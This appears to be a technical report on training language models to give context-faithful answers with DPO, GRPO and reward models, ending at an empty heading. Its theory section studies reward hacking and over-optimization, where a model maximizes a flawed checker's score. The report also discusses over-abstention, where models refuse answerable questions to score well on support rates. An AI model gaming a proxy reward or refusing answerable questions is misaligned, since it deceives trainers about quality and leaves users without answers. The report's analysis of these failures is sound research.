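# Training Language Models to Give Faithful Answers with Rewards and Preference Data

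## What a faithful answer is and how models are trained to give one

Language models often answer questions using a text supplied with the question, called the context, such as a manual, a medical record or a retrieved news article. A faithful model makes only claims that the context supports, and declines to answer when the context does not settle the question. Models often fall short of this because they answer from what they learned in training instead of from the context. Developers can try to correct this by training the model further, either with a score for each answer it produces or with pairs of better and worse answers.

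A model that finished training in early 2025 would have learned that the president of Peru is Dina Boluarte. A user might give it ABC News' *Keiko Fujimori is inaugurated as Peru's president following a narrow election victory* (2026), which reports that Fujimori took office in July 2026 after winning a runoff in June, and ask who the president is. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) defines a knowledge conflict as a case like this, where the context contradicts what the model learned in training. Its experiments create such conflicts by swapping one name in a passage for another.

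### Faithful and factual answers

"Keiko Fujimori" is both the faithful answer here and the factual answer, meaning the one that is true of the world. The two can differ when the context is wrong. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a passage in which the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić, who is really a Bosnian politician. Asked who heads the country Moore is a citizen of, a faithful model answers Komšić, although the factual answer is Charles III. Invented passages are convenient for experiments because a model cannot get the context's answer from memory.

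Training a model to be faithful means training it to repeat what a document says, even when the document is wrong. This is done because whoever supplies a document has usually decided to rely on it, and the model has no good way to check whether what it learned in training is newer or more accurate. The drawback is that if a search returns a page with false information, a faithful model will repeat the error.

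Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction for summarising systems in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Human readers found substantial amounts of invented content in the output of every system tested. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) makes the same distinction for current models, separating output that departs from real-world facts from output that contradicts, ignores or adds to the context. A reply can be factual but unfaithful if it adds something true that the context doesn't contain. For example, a reply that names Fujimori and mentions that her father Alberto was also president is accurate, but it is not faithful if the article never mentions her father. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) isolates this case, using a dataset's short reference answers as the source text. A correct answer with a true extra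 detail counts as a hallucination under the faithfulness criterion but not as an error under the factual one.

Researchers also call a model's reasoning "faithful" when the steps it writes before answering reflect the computation that produced the answer. A model might write that the article names Fujimori and that the answer is therefore Fujimori, when it actually picked the name because it came last in the prompt. Comparing the answer with the article cannot reveal this, even if the written steps are checked too, as in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), which requires both to stay within the context. This report is about whether the context supports the answer, however the model produced it.

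### Where the context comes from

In most applications a program finds the context. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the standard arrangement in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and the name is usually shortened to RAG. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A retriever turned the question and each chunk into a list of numbers and picked the chunks whose numbers best matched the question's. The generator, which is the language model itself, then read the question together with each of these chunks and wrote the answer.

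One of Lewis and colleagues' experiments amounts to an early test of faithfulness, although they ran it to show that RAG is easy to update. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked one model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" using Wikipedia text from one date or the other. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly from the 2016 text and 68% of the 2018 leaders from the 2018 text. When the dates didn't match, it scored 12% and 4%. So its answers mostly followed the text, without retraining. Lewis and colleagues also counted it as a strength that, on one set of questions, the model was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Many of those answers would count as unfaithful, unless the passages held enough clues to work them out.

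Newer models have memorized much more, and the problem persists. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), which introduces a rival method called ProbeRAG, reports that the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 71% to 56% when the passages contradicted the model's memory.

### Examples, pairs and scores

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those answers more probable. For Peru, the training example would be the article, the question and the answer "Keiko Fujimori". *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes several training methods as one formula, in which the methods differ in the coefficient they give each answer. For SFT the coefficient is always 1, so training pushes the model equally towards every example answer and never marks "Dina Boluarte"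 as wrong.

A preference pair adds that information by marking the better of two answers to the same prompt. Bi and colleagues pair the answer that follows the context with one that follows the model's memory, which they call the stubborn response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that people can often compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, observe that having another language model compare the answers saves a great deal of human labour but introduces that model's biases, such as favouring its own output and being sensitive to the order of the answers.

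From many pairs a trainer can build a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the first should be chosen 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

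Rewards don't have to come from preferences. If the trainer knows the right answer, a simple rule can compare the model's answer with it. For longer answers, a common choice is a checker, a model or rule that decides whether a text supports a sentence or a whole answer. Maynez and colleagues found that models built to judge whether one text follows from another tracked human ratings of faithfulness better than the standard scores for summaries did, and they suggested using such models in training as well as evaluation. Today the checker is often a general language model with written instructions. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), it is instructed to return PASS if the context supports everything in the answer, even if the answer is incomplete or irrelevant. The answer "Peru has a president" would pass if the context supported it, whatever the question was. Even an accurate checker can therefore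 make a poor reward when used alone.

Given a score, reinforcement learning does the rest: the model produces answers, the reward model or checker scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The difficulty is that a score is only trustworthy on answers resembling those it was built for, and a model under training may wander off into answers that score well and are bad. Trainers therefore usually add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Training then maximises

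$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt with its context, y is an answer, π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this training began. β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the frozen copy. A sampled answer that has become twice as probable as it was in the frozen copy adds log 2, about 0.69, to the divergence, so at β = 0.1 the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.07. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and prevents the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

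### The DPO loss

This procedure is laborious, since it involves training several models and generating answers throughout. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets from pairs to a trained model in one step. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution. The ideal model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio between new and old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A preference depends on the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss in the model's own probabilities, with y_w for the better answer and y_l for the worse:

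$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The full loss averages this over all pairs. For one pair, let the better answer be "Keiko Fujimori", with probability 0.2 before training, and the worse one "Dina Boluarte", with probability 0.6. At the start, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so both ratios are 1, their logs are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Suppose that after some updates the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. The ratios are now 2 and ½, and their logs, 0.69 and −0.69, differ by 1.39. With β = 0.5, the bracket is 0.69, σ(0.69) is 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.41.

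Each update pushes the probability of the better answer up and that of the worse one down, with a weight that shrinks as the model learns to order the pair correctly (from 0.5 to 0.33 in this example). But the loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it would still be 0.41 if Fujimori had fallen to 0.1 and Boluarte to 0.075, with the lost probability going to a third answer that appears in no pair.

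### The GRPO advantage

DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed file of pairs, which, as Pan and colleagues point out, does not adapt as the model changes. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, scores answers that the model produces during training. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced it for mathematics, samples a group of answers to each question, 64 of them in its own experiments, and computes for each answer i an advantage:

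$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer receives that advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. A cap limits the incentive to change these probabilities a lot in one step, and the loss also includes a KL penalty. Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward, whereas this method uses the group's average.

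For example, when the context contains the answer, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, give a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". Suppose the model answers the Peru question four times, twice correctly, once wrongly and once with "I don't know". The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
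|---|---|---|---|
| Keiko Fujimori | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Keiko Fujimori | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Dina Boluarte | 0 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| I don't know | −1 | −1.25 | −1.51 |

The standard deviation here uses a divisor of four. Some software uses three, which would make every advantage about an eighth smaller. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. The paper also adds a small constant to the denominator of the advantage, because the standard deviation is zero when all the rewards in a group are identical. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards.

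Because the scale is relative, an answer's advantage depends on the other answers it is compared with. If the other three answers had all been "I don't know", "Dina Boluarte" would have been above the mean, with an advantage of 1.73, and the update would have reinforced an answer that contradicts the article. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

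GRPO can directly reinforce only answers that the model already sometimes produces. In *DeepSeekMath*'s tests, training made the most common answer among many samples right more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. This suggests that training made good answers more frequent but added little new ability. This limit probably matters less for faithfulness than for mathematics, since most models can already copy a name out of an article.

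### How studies measure the result

Under a knowledge conflict, one can count which source each answer follows. Bi and colleagues define a reluctance ratio, M_R = P_o / (P_c + P_o), where P_c is the share of answers that match the context and P_o is the share that match the original fact. If 100 questions produce 60 answers from the context, 20 from memory and 20 that match neither, M_R is 20/80, or 25%. A model that gives 6 answers from the context, 2 from memory and 92 that match neither has the same M_R, so the ratio means little without P_c.

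For longer answers, a checker goes through the sentences and measures the share it finds supported, so an answer with three supported sentences out of four scores 75%. In some studies, such as *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, the checker instead judges the answer as a whole, and one unsupported sentence can make the whole answer fail. Both methods give high scores to refusals. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question scores 100%, because it makes no unsupported claims. ChatGPT-5-mini had high faithfulness scores under a prompt that warned against making things up, but the paper attributes them largely to refusals, because the model had also stopped finding facts that were in the text. Support rates therefore need to be reported alongside a measure of correct answers.

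The remaining approach varies whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. Zhang and colleagues take a question with a sufficient passage and make a second version of the passage that lacks the key information. In the Fujimori example, this would mean removing her name from the article. Answer accuracy is the share of correct answers when the context is sufficient, and abstention accuracy is the share of "I don't know" replies when it is not. Declining despite sufficient context is over-abstention, and answering despite insufficient context is over-answering. A model that replies "Keiko Fujimori" when given the edited article is factually correct but still over-answers, and Zhang and colleagues count such replies separately as leakage from memory. A language model usually classifies the replies. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), for instance, it labels each one as correct, abstaining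 or hallucinated. Of the measures described here, answer and abstention accuracy together are the hardest to game, because a model that always answers scores zero on abstention accuracy and one that always declines scores zero on answer accuracy.

### The claim under test

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* argues that preference methods depend heavily on "carefully designed reward functions" and on large, high-quality preference datasets that are costly to collect. It makes this argument in its introduction to motivate a different approach. There it also criticizes lighter interventions, saying that prompts that work in one domain fail in another and that changes to decoding (the step that picks each next word) break down when the passages are noisy. Pan and colleagues also hold that reward design fundamentally governs how well reinforcement learning works for reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* notes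 that all the methods it compares rely completely on the reward, although about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical steps that trained annotators carefully labeled.

The formulas already weaken the claim slightly, because a single method need not require both careful design and large, costly data. DPO has no separate reward function to design, so the care goes into choosing which answers to pair. Bi and colleagues produced their pairs from database facts with templates and a language model instead of paying people to compare answers. GRPO needs no pairs, only a score for every answer it samples. Evidence that one requirement holds therefore doesn't show that the other does. Careful design would be unnecessary if a crude reward produced faithful answers that held up on new kinds of passages, and large, costly data would be unnecessary if a small set of cheap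 pairs did the same.

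## What theory says about rewards and preference data

We can settle part of the claim about reward design and preference data mathematically. For a given reward, we can work out what model completely successful training would produce, and how much that model depends on the reward's details. A similar analysis shows what a fixed set of preference pairs leaves undetermined.

### The best model under a KL penalty

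The DPO derivation in the previous section started from the best solution to the KL-penalised objective. That solution has a short proof. For a single prompt, with Z as the rescaling factor, the solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective for any model π, the terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

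$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β log Z is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the one best model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also uses the last term to measure the loss from a bad reward. If π\* is the optimum for the true reward and training has instead reached the optimum for a checker, the shortfall is β times the KL divergence of the checker's optimum from π\*.

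### Yes/no and graded rewards

Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer without errors and 0 for any other. Training then multiplies the probability of every error-free answer by the same factor. If one of them was twice as probable as another before training, it still is afterwards. When a share A of the answers was error-free at the start, the share at the optimum is

$$A' = \frac{A\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - A + A\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

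With A = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponential is 7.39, and the share rises from 60% to 92%.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of this kind. The reward is 1 when a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages. The abstract of the later conference version states, as a theoretical result, that the training leaves the distribution of error-free answers unchanged, and gives this as a reason why the method preserves a model's other abilities.

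A graded reward behaves differently. Suppose a checker gives the bare name "Keiko Fujimori" a score of 1 and a longer answer 0.8, though the article fully supports both. Wrong answers still get 0, and β is still 0.5.

| Answer to the Peru question | Before | After yes/no reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keiko Fujimori | 40% | 61% | 68% |
| Keiko Fujimori, who won the June runoff | 20% | 31% | 23% |
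| Dina Boluarte | 30% | 6% | 7% |
| Another wrong name | 10% | 2% | 2% |

The ratio between the two good answers stays at 2 to 1 under the yes/no reward but changes to about 3 to 1 under the graded one. In general, a score difference of Δ multiplies the ratio by exp(Δ/β). Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.001 for their larger model. Taken at face value, that β would turn a score difference of 0.01 into a factor of about 22,000. Any slight bias in the checker, for example towards short answers or a certain style, would then largely determine which faithful answer the model gives.

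The yes/no reward discards information. An answer with one error in ten claims gets the same 0 as an answer with ten errors, so the model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every answer has an error.

The value of β is also hard to interpret by itself. Dymetman calculates that a target of 90% valid answers requires a β of 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, but 0.45 if it starts at 50%. Two studies that use the same β therefore have different targets if their models start at different rates.

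The result about yes/no rewards gives limited protection because it applies to individual answers, not to kinds of answer. Even a perfect yes/no checker pushes a model towards saying less. Suppose a model writes 50 short replies, 45 of them error-free, and 50 long replies, 15 of them error-free. Removing every reply with an error raises the share of short replies from half to three quarters. "I don't know" contains no errors, so it becomes more common too.

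Real checkers also make mistakes, and training multiplies the unfaithful answers they wrongly pass by the same factor as the faithful ones. Suppose 60% of the answers are faithful and the checker wrongly passes a tenth of the rest. With β = 0.5, the faithful share then rises to 87%, compared with 92% under a perfect checker, and no smaller β can raise it above 94%. A formula in *The Invisible Leash* (2025) implies that the factor can never exceed one divided by the share of answers that passed at the start. The limit is 1.56 in this example, so a loophole that the model rarely used before training would remain rare. If only 1% of the answers had passed, the factor could approach 100.

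All of this assumes that the model can represent π\*, and Dymetman argues that language models often can't. Spreading probability over all valid answers in their original proportions is much harder than memorizing one valid answer. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, but the model can see only the middle symbol when it chooses the last. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The ideal solution would have given about half of the probability to the other six valid sequences. Dymetman presents the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. If it holds for faithfulness training, a low β could produce a model that gives only a few stock replies.

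### When declining pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A model whose chance of being right is p earns p − c(1 − p) on average by answering. This is more than zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. If the penalty c is 0, the threshold is zero and guessing always increases the expected reward. The probability p refers to questions that look alike to the model. If the model could recognize each training question, it could memorize the answer.

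Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this reasoning to the tests by which developers judge their models. They show that if a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues conclude that new tests for hallucination won't be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is the same rule solved for c. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

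Their proof concerns the best strategy for taking a test. They argue from incentives, but do not prove, that such tests explain why trained models guess. Most of their examples are questions that a model answers from memory, such as a person's birthday, but the same arithmetic applies when the model is unsure whether a passage contains the answer.

Questions with a context offer another way to discourage guessing. The trainer can include passages that lack the answer and give 1 for declining in those cases. Let s be the chance, as far as the model can tell, that the context is sufficient. Declining now earns 1 − s on average, so answering pays when

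$$p > \frac{c + 1 - s}{1 + c}$$

Even with no penalty for wrong answers, the model should now decline when its chance of being right is below the chance that the context is insufficient. If it estimates a 40% chance that the context is sufficient and a 35% chance that its best answer is right, it should decline, because 35% is less than the 60% chance that the context is insufficient. A suitable mix of training questions can therefore partly replace a carefully chosen penalty.

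*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the penalty from the model's rates of correct and wrong answers before training, rather than by hand. A correct response earns a reward equal to the initial rate of wrong answers, a wrong answer gets a penalty equal to the initial rate of correct ones, and declining an answerable question earns 0. For a model that starts with 60% correct and 30% wrong, this amounts to c = 2, so the threshold is two thirds if the context is certainly sufficient. For a weaker model with these rates reversed, the threshold is one third, which gives it more reason to guess. Gui and colleagues also prove that maximizing correct answers alone drives over-abstention to zero but makes the model guess at everything, while minimizing wrong answers alone makes it decline everything.

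The yes/no reward of Chen and colleagues gives 1 for both a correct answer and "I don't know", so declining is always at least as good as answering, and a model that always declined would get the maximum reward. Only the KL penalty keeps the model answering. If the model started with 50% correct answers, 40% wrong answers and 10% refusals, removing the wrong answers would leave 83% correct answers and 17% refusals. This works only if the starting model already declines some of the time, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge when they explain why they start from a fully trained chat model.

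### When a proxy reward goes wrong

A checker's score is a proxy, or stand-in, for what the trainer wants. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of models in the opposite order from the true reward. They prove that when models can mix their answers in any proportions, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all models exactly as the true reward does, or unless either the proxy or the true reward gives every model the same score.

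A small example shows why. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a full faithful answer, 0.5 for a vague faithful answer and 0 for an unfaithful answer. A checker that tests only for support gives them 1, 1 and 0. One model gives the full answer 80% of the time and an unfaithful one otherwise, so its true and proxy rewards are both 0.8. A second model always gives the vague answer, so its true reward is 0.5 and its proxy reward is 1. Moving from the first model to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, even though the checker made no mistakes. If each model had to give the same kind of answer every time, no such pair would exist. This fits another result of Skalse and colleagues, that any finite set of models allows some useful proxies that are not hackable.

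The definition is strict because it counts a proxy as hackable whenever a bad move exists, even if training would not make it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call for work on proxies that are safe under limited optimization. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, in which hacking occurs only when a model optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the model it started from. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable under this looser definition.

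Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they let a large reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The true score, given by the large model, first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. This pattern is called over-optimization. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

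$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The curve returns to zero at e times that distance, so by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, the whole gain is gone. In these experiments a KL penalty did not raise the true score that a model reached at a given divergence. It acted like stopping the training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

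DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments are used as the true score.

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Above that, more data led to higher true scores and less over-optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how fast the benefit grows. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

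$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

So extra comparisons help only if the model may also move further, and moving further helps only with enough comparisons to guide it. The formula fitted well in tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, though log M without the square root fitted almost as well. Over that range, the square root of log M grows by only 40%. The trend also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

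This weakens the claim that preference datasets must be large and high-quality, at least for a trainer who already has a few thousand comparisons. But the theory assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. The experiments used a model's preferences on general chat prompts, and they selected or reweighted answers that a language model had already written rather than training the model. Faithfulness training may also need fewer comparisons, because a checker that can already compare an answer with a passage does not have to learn to do so from preference pairs.

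Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether a KL penalty can make up for errors in the reward depends on how common extreme errors are. They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A model that gives answers with errors above 1,000 just 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward, at a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.15. If the errors are above 100,000, the model needs them only 0.01% of the time for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0025. A model can therefore have an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being almost identical to the original and no better. If the chance of an error above t were instead exp(−t), the same gain would require a divergence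 of about 10 in both cases.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, the true quality of the best model instead grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The two open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, so that case can't arise with a checker whose scores run from 0 to 1.

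Ordinary over-optimization remains possible, because the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence is why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall. In their example, a proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but its scores for mediocre answers are noisy. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks mediocre answers that scored well by chance, and true quality ends up no better than average. A checker that was erratic on vague answers and precise on detailed ones could fail in a similar way. To rule this out, a trainer would have to know how the checker's errors vary with the kind of answer, which its overall accuracy does not show.

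### What fixed pairs leave undetermined

The DPO loss depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of paired answers, so the pair "Keiko Fujimori" and "Dina Boluarte" doesn't determine how much probability a third name gets. If the pairs connect every possible answer to every other, directly or through a chain of pairs, the ratios determine the whole distribution, because probabilities add up to one. With unlimited data, DPO then reaches the optimum π\*.

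Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a version of this in terms of coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible answers the data includes. In general, methods like DPO reach the best model only if the pairs cover all the answers that any model might give. Reinforcement learning that samples from the current model needs coverage only of answers that a model close to the original might give. If training starts to favour a third name, the model will produce that name when sampled, and both the reward and the KL penalty will reflect it, whereas nothing would in training on a fixed set of pairs.

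However, sampling new answers helps only if the reward is accurate on them. Pan and colleagues note that a reward model has to extrapolate as the language model moves away from the data, and that small changes in wording can change the reward model's scores considerably. Aouad and colleagues cite a related 2023 result that a model trained on the most likely reward estimate can fail where one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds, given sufficient coverage.

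For a trainer with a limited budget, the variety of the pairs can therefore matter more than their number. A thousand pairs that each compare an answer from the context with one from the model's memory contain no information about refusals or about answers that mix the two sources. Such pairs might still work well in practice, because a neural network generalizes from some answers to others, and the theorem does not account for how it does this.

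*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which DPO lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, which it calls likelihood displacement. The loss permits this as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. It happens because a model computes all its answers with the same weights. When its internal representations of the two answers are very similar, an update that makes one less probable tends to make the other less probable too, and the lost probability moves to other answers. In one of the paper's examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" much more probable. In another, training a chat model to refuse unsafe requests made it refuse less often.

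How much this harms faithfulness depends on where the probability goes. If it moves from "Keiko Fujimori" to "President Keiko Fujimori", the answer is still correct. If it moves to "I don't know", the model abstains too often, and if it moves to another politician's name, the answer is wrong. A trainer can detect the problem by tracking the probability of the preferred answers, since the loss and the share of correctly ordered pairs can both improve while that probability falls. Razin and colleagues propose removing the pairs whose two answers have the most similar representations. Pairs made by changing one detail in an otherwise identical answer may be especially likely to cause the problem, even though they are easy to produce and their labels are correct.

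## Experiments that train on pairs of better and worse answers

Early work on preference pairs relied on people to pick the better answer. In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare summaries and trained a summarising model on their choices. In 2022, DeepMind used human judgments to train GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations from web pages. These labels are expensive when the rater has to check every claim. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a project in which professional fact-checkers spent about nine minutes on each model-written biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000.

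Tian and colleagues used software to rank the answers instead. They had a language model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into individual claims, and a small model checked the claims against Wikipedia. When two biographies of the same person were compared, the one with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people gave up to 13,320 pairs. Checking all 2,960 biographies at the fact-checkers' rate would have cost nearly $12,000.

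After DPO on such pairs, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model had an error rate 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers. The same software ranked the training answers and measured the result, so some of the gain may come from the software's consistent mistakes. The prompts also contained no context for the answers to be faithful to, so the study is evidence only about factual accuracy.

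### Pairs built from swapped facts

Bi and colleagues decided in advance what each passage would support, so they didn't need a checker. They took 30,295 facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples such as (Kyiv, continent, Europe). The subjects came from heavily visited Wikipedia pages, so models were likely to remember the truth about them. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words that included it. A program then replaced the true name with a false one of the same type, such as "Europe" with "South America" in the passage about Kyiv.

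The resulting benchmark, ConFiQA, has 18,000 items. A third of them depend on a single swapped fact. Another third require a chain of two to four facts, one of which is swapped. The rest also require a chain, but every fact in it is swapped.

The Bobby Moore question belongs to this last group. Its true chain runs from Moore to the United Kingdom and then to Charles III. The program changes Moore's citizenship to the United States and, because the next link must now start there, replaces the American president with Željko Komšić. The passage describes Moore helping the American team win the 1966 World Cup and the United States under President Komšić. Fixed sentence templates turn the false chain into the preferred answer and the true chain into the rejected one, so the two answers differ only in the names.

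DPO on these pairs had a large effect on all four models. The table gives the share of single-fact questions on which each model followed the passage.

| Model | Before training | Best prompt wording | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

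The prompt in the third column presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer in Bob's opinion. For Llama-3-8B, it did better than the other wording tested but worse than no change. On chains with one swapped fact, this prompt scored 52.0% with Llama-2-7B, close to DPO's 54.3%. With Llama-3-8B, it lowered the score from 30.6% to 24.0%, while DPO raised it to 54.6%.

Bi and colleagues trained on the faithful answers alone and conclude that SFT doesn't teach models a general aim of following the context, but their SFT results are suspicious. SFT usually changes at least the form of a model's answers, and here it didn't. The share of Llama-2-7B's replies that exactly matched the expected answer was 0.5% before training, 0.4% after SFT and 64.7% after DPO. The simplest explanation is that the SFT run hardly changed the models, perhaps because its settings were too conservative.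 In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the rejected answers were necessary.

Bi and colleagues also don't report how many pairs they trained on, or whether they kept the training items out of the test. Some of the gain on ConFiQA might therefore come from familiarity with its items. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the model also changed on other data. One test used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with the answers in the passages swapped for different ones. Training raised the share of Llama-3-8B's replies that mentioned the passage's answer from 60.7% to 98.4%, and lowered the share that mentioned the real answer from 69.5% to 8.5%. The two starting figures add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the original replies gave both answers, and much of what the model learned was to leave out the answer it remembered.

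Whether that is an improvement depends on the user. ConFiQA's measure of context-following excludes any reply that also gives the original answer. For example, one of its passages names Hikaru Nakamura as the author of *The Silmarillion*. A reply that repeated this but added that J.R.R. Tolkien was the real author would count as a failure, although many readers would prefer it. The training did little damage to the models' answers when no passage was given. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, moved by about two points at most.

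### What swapped names leave out

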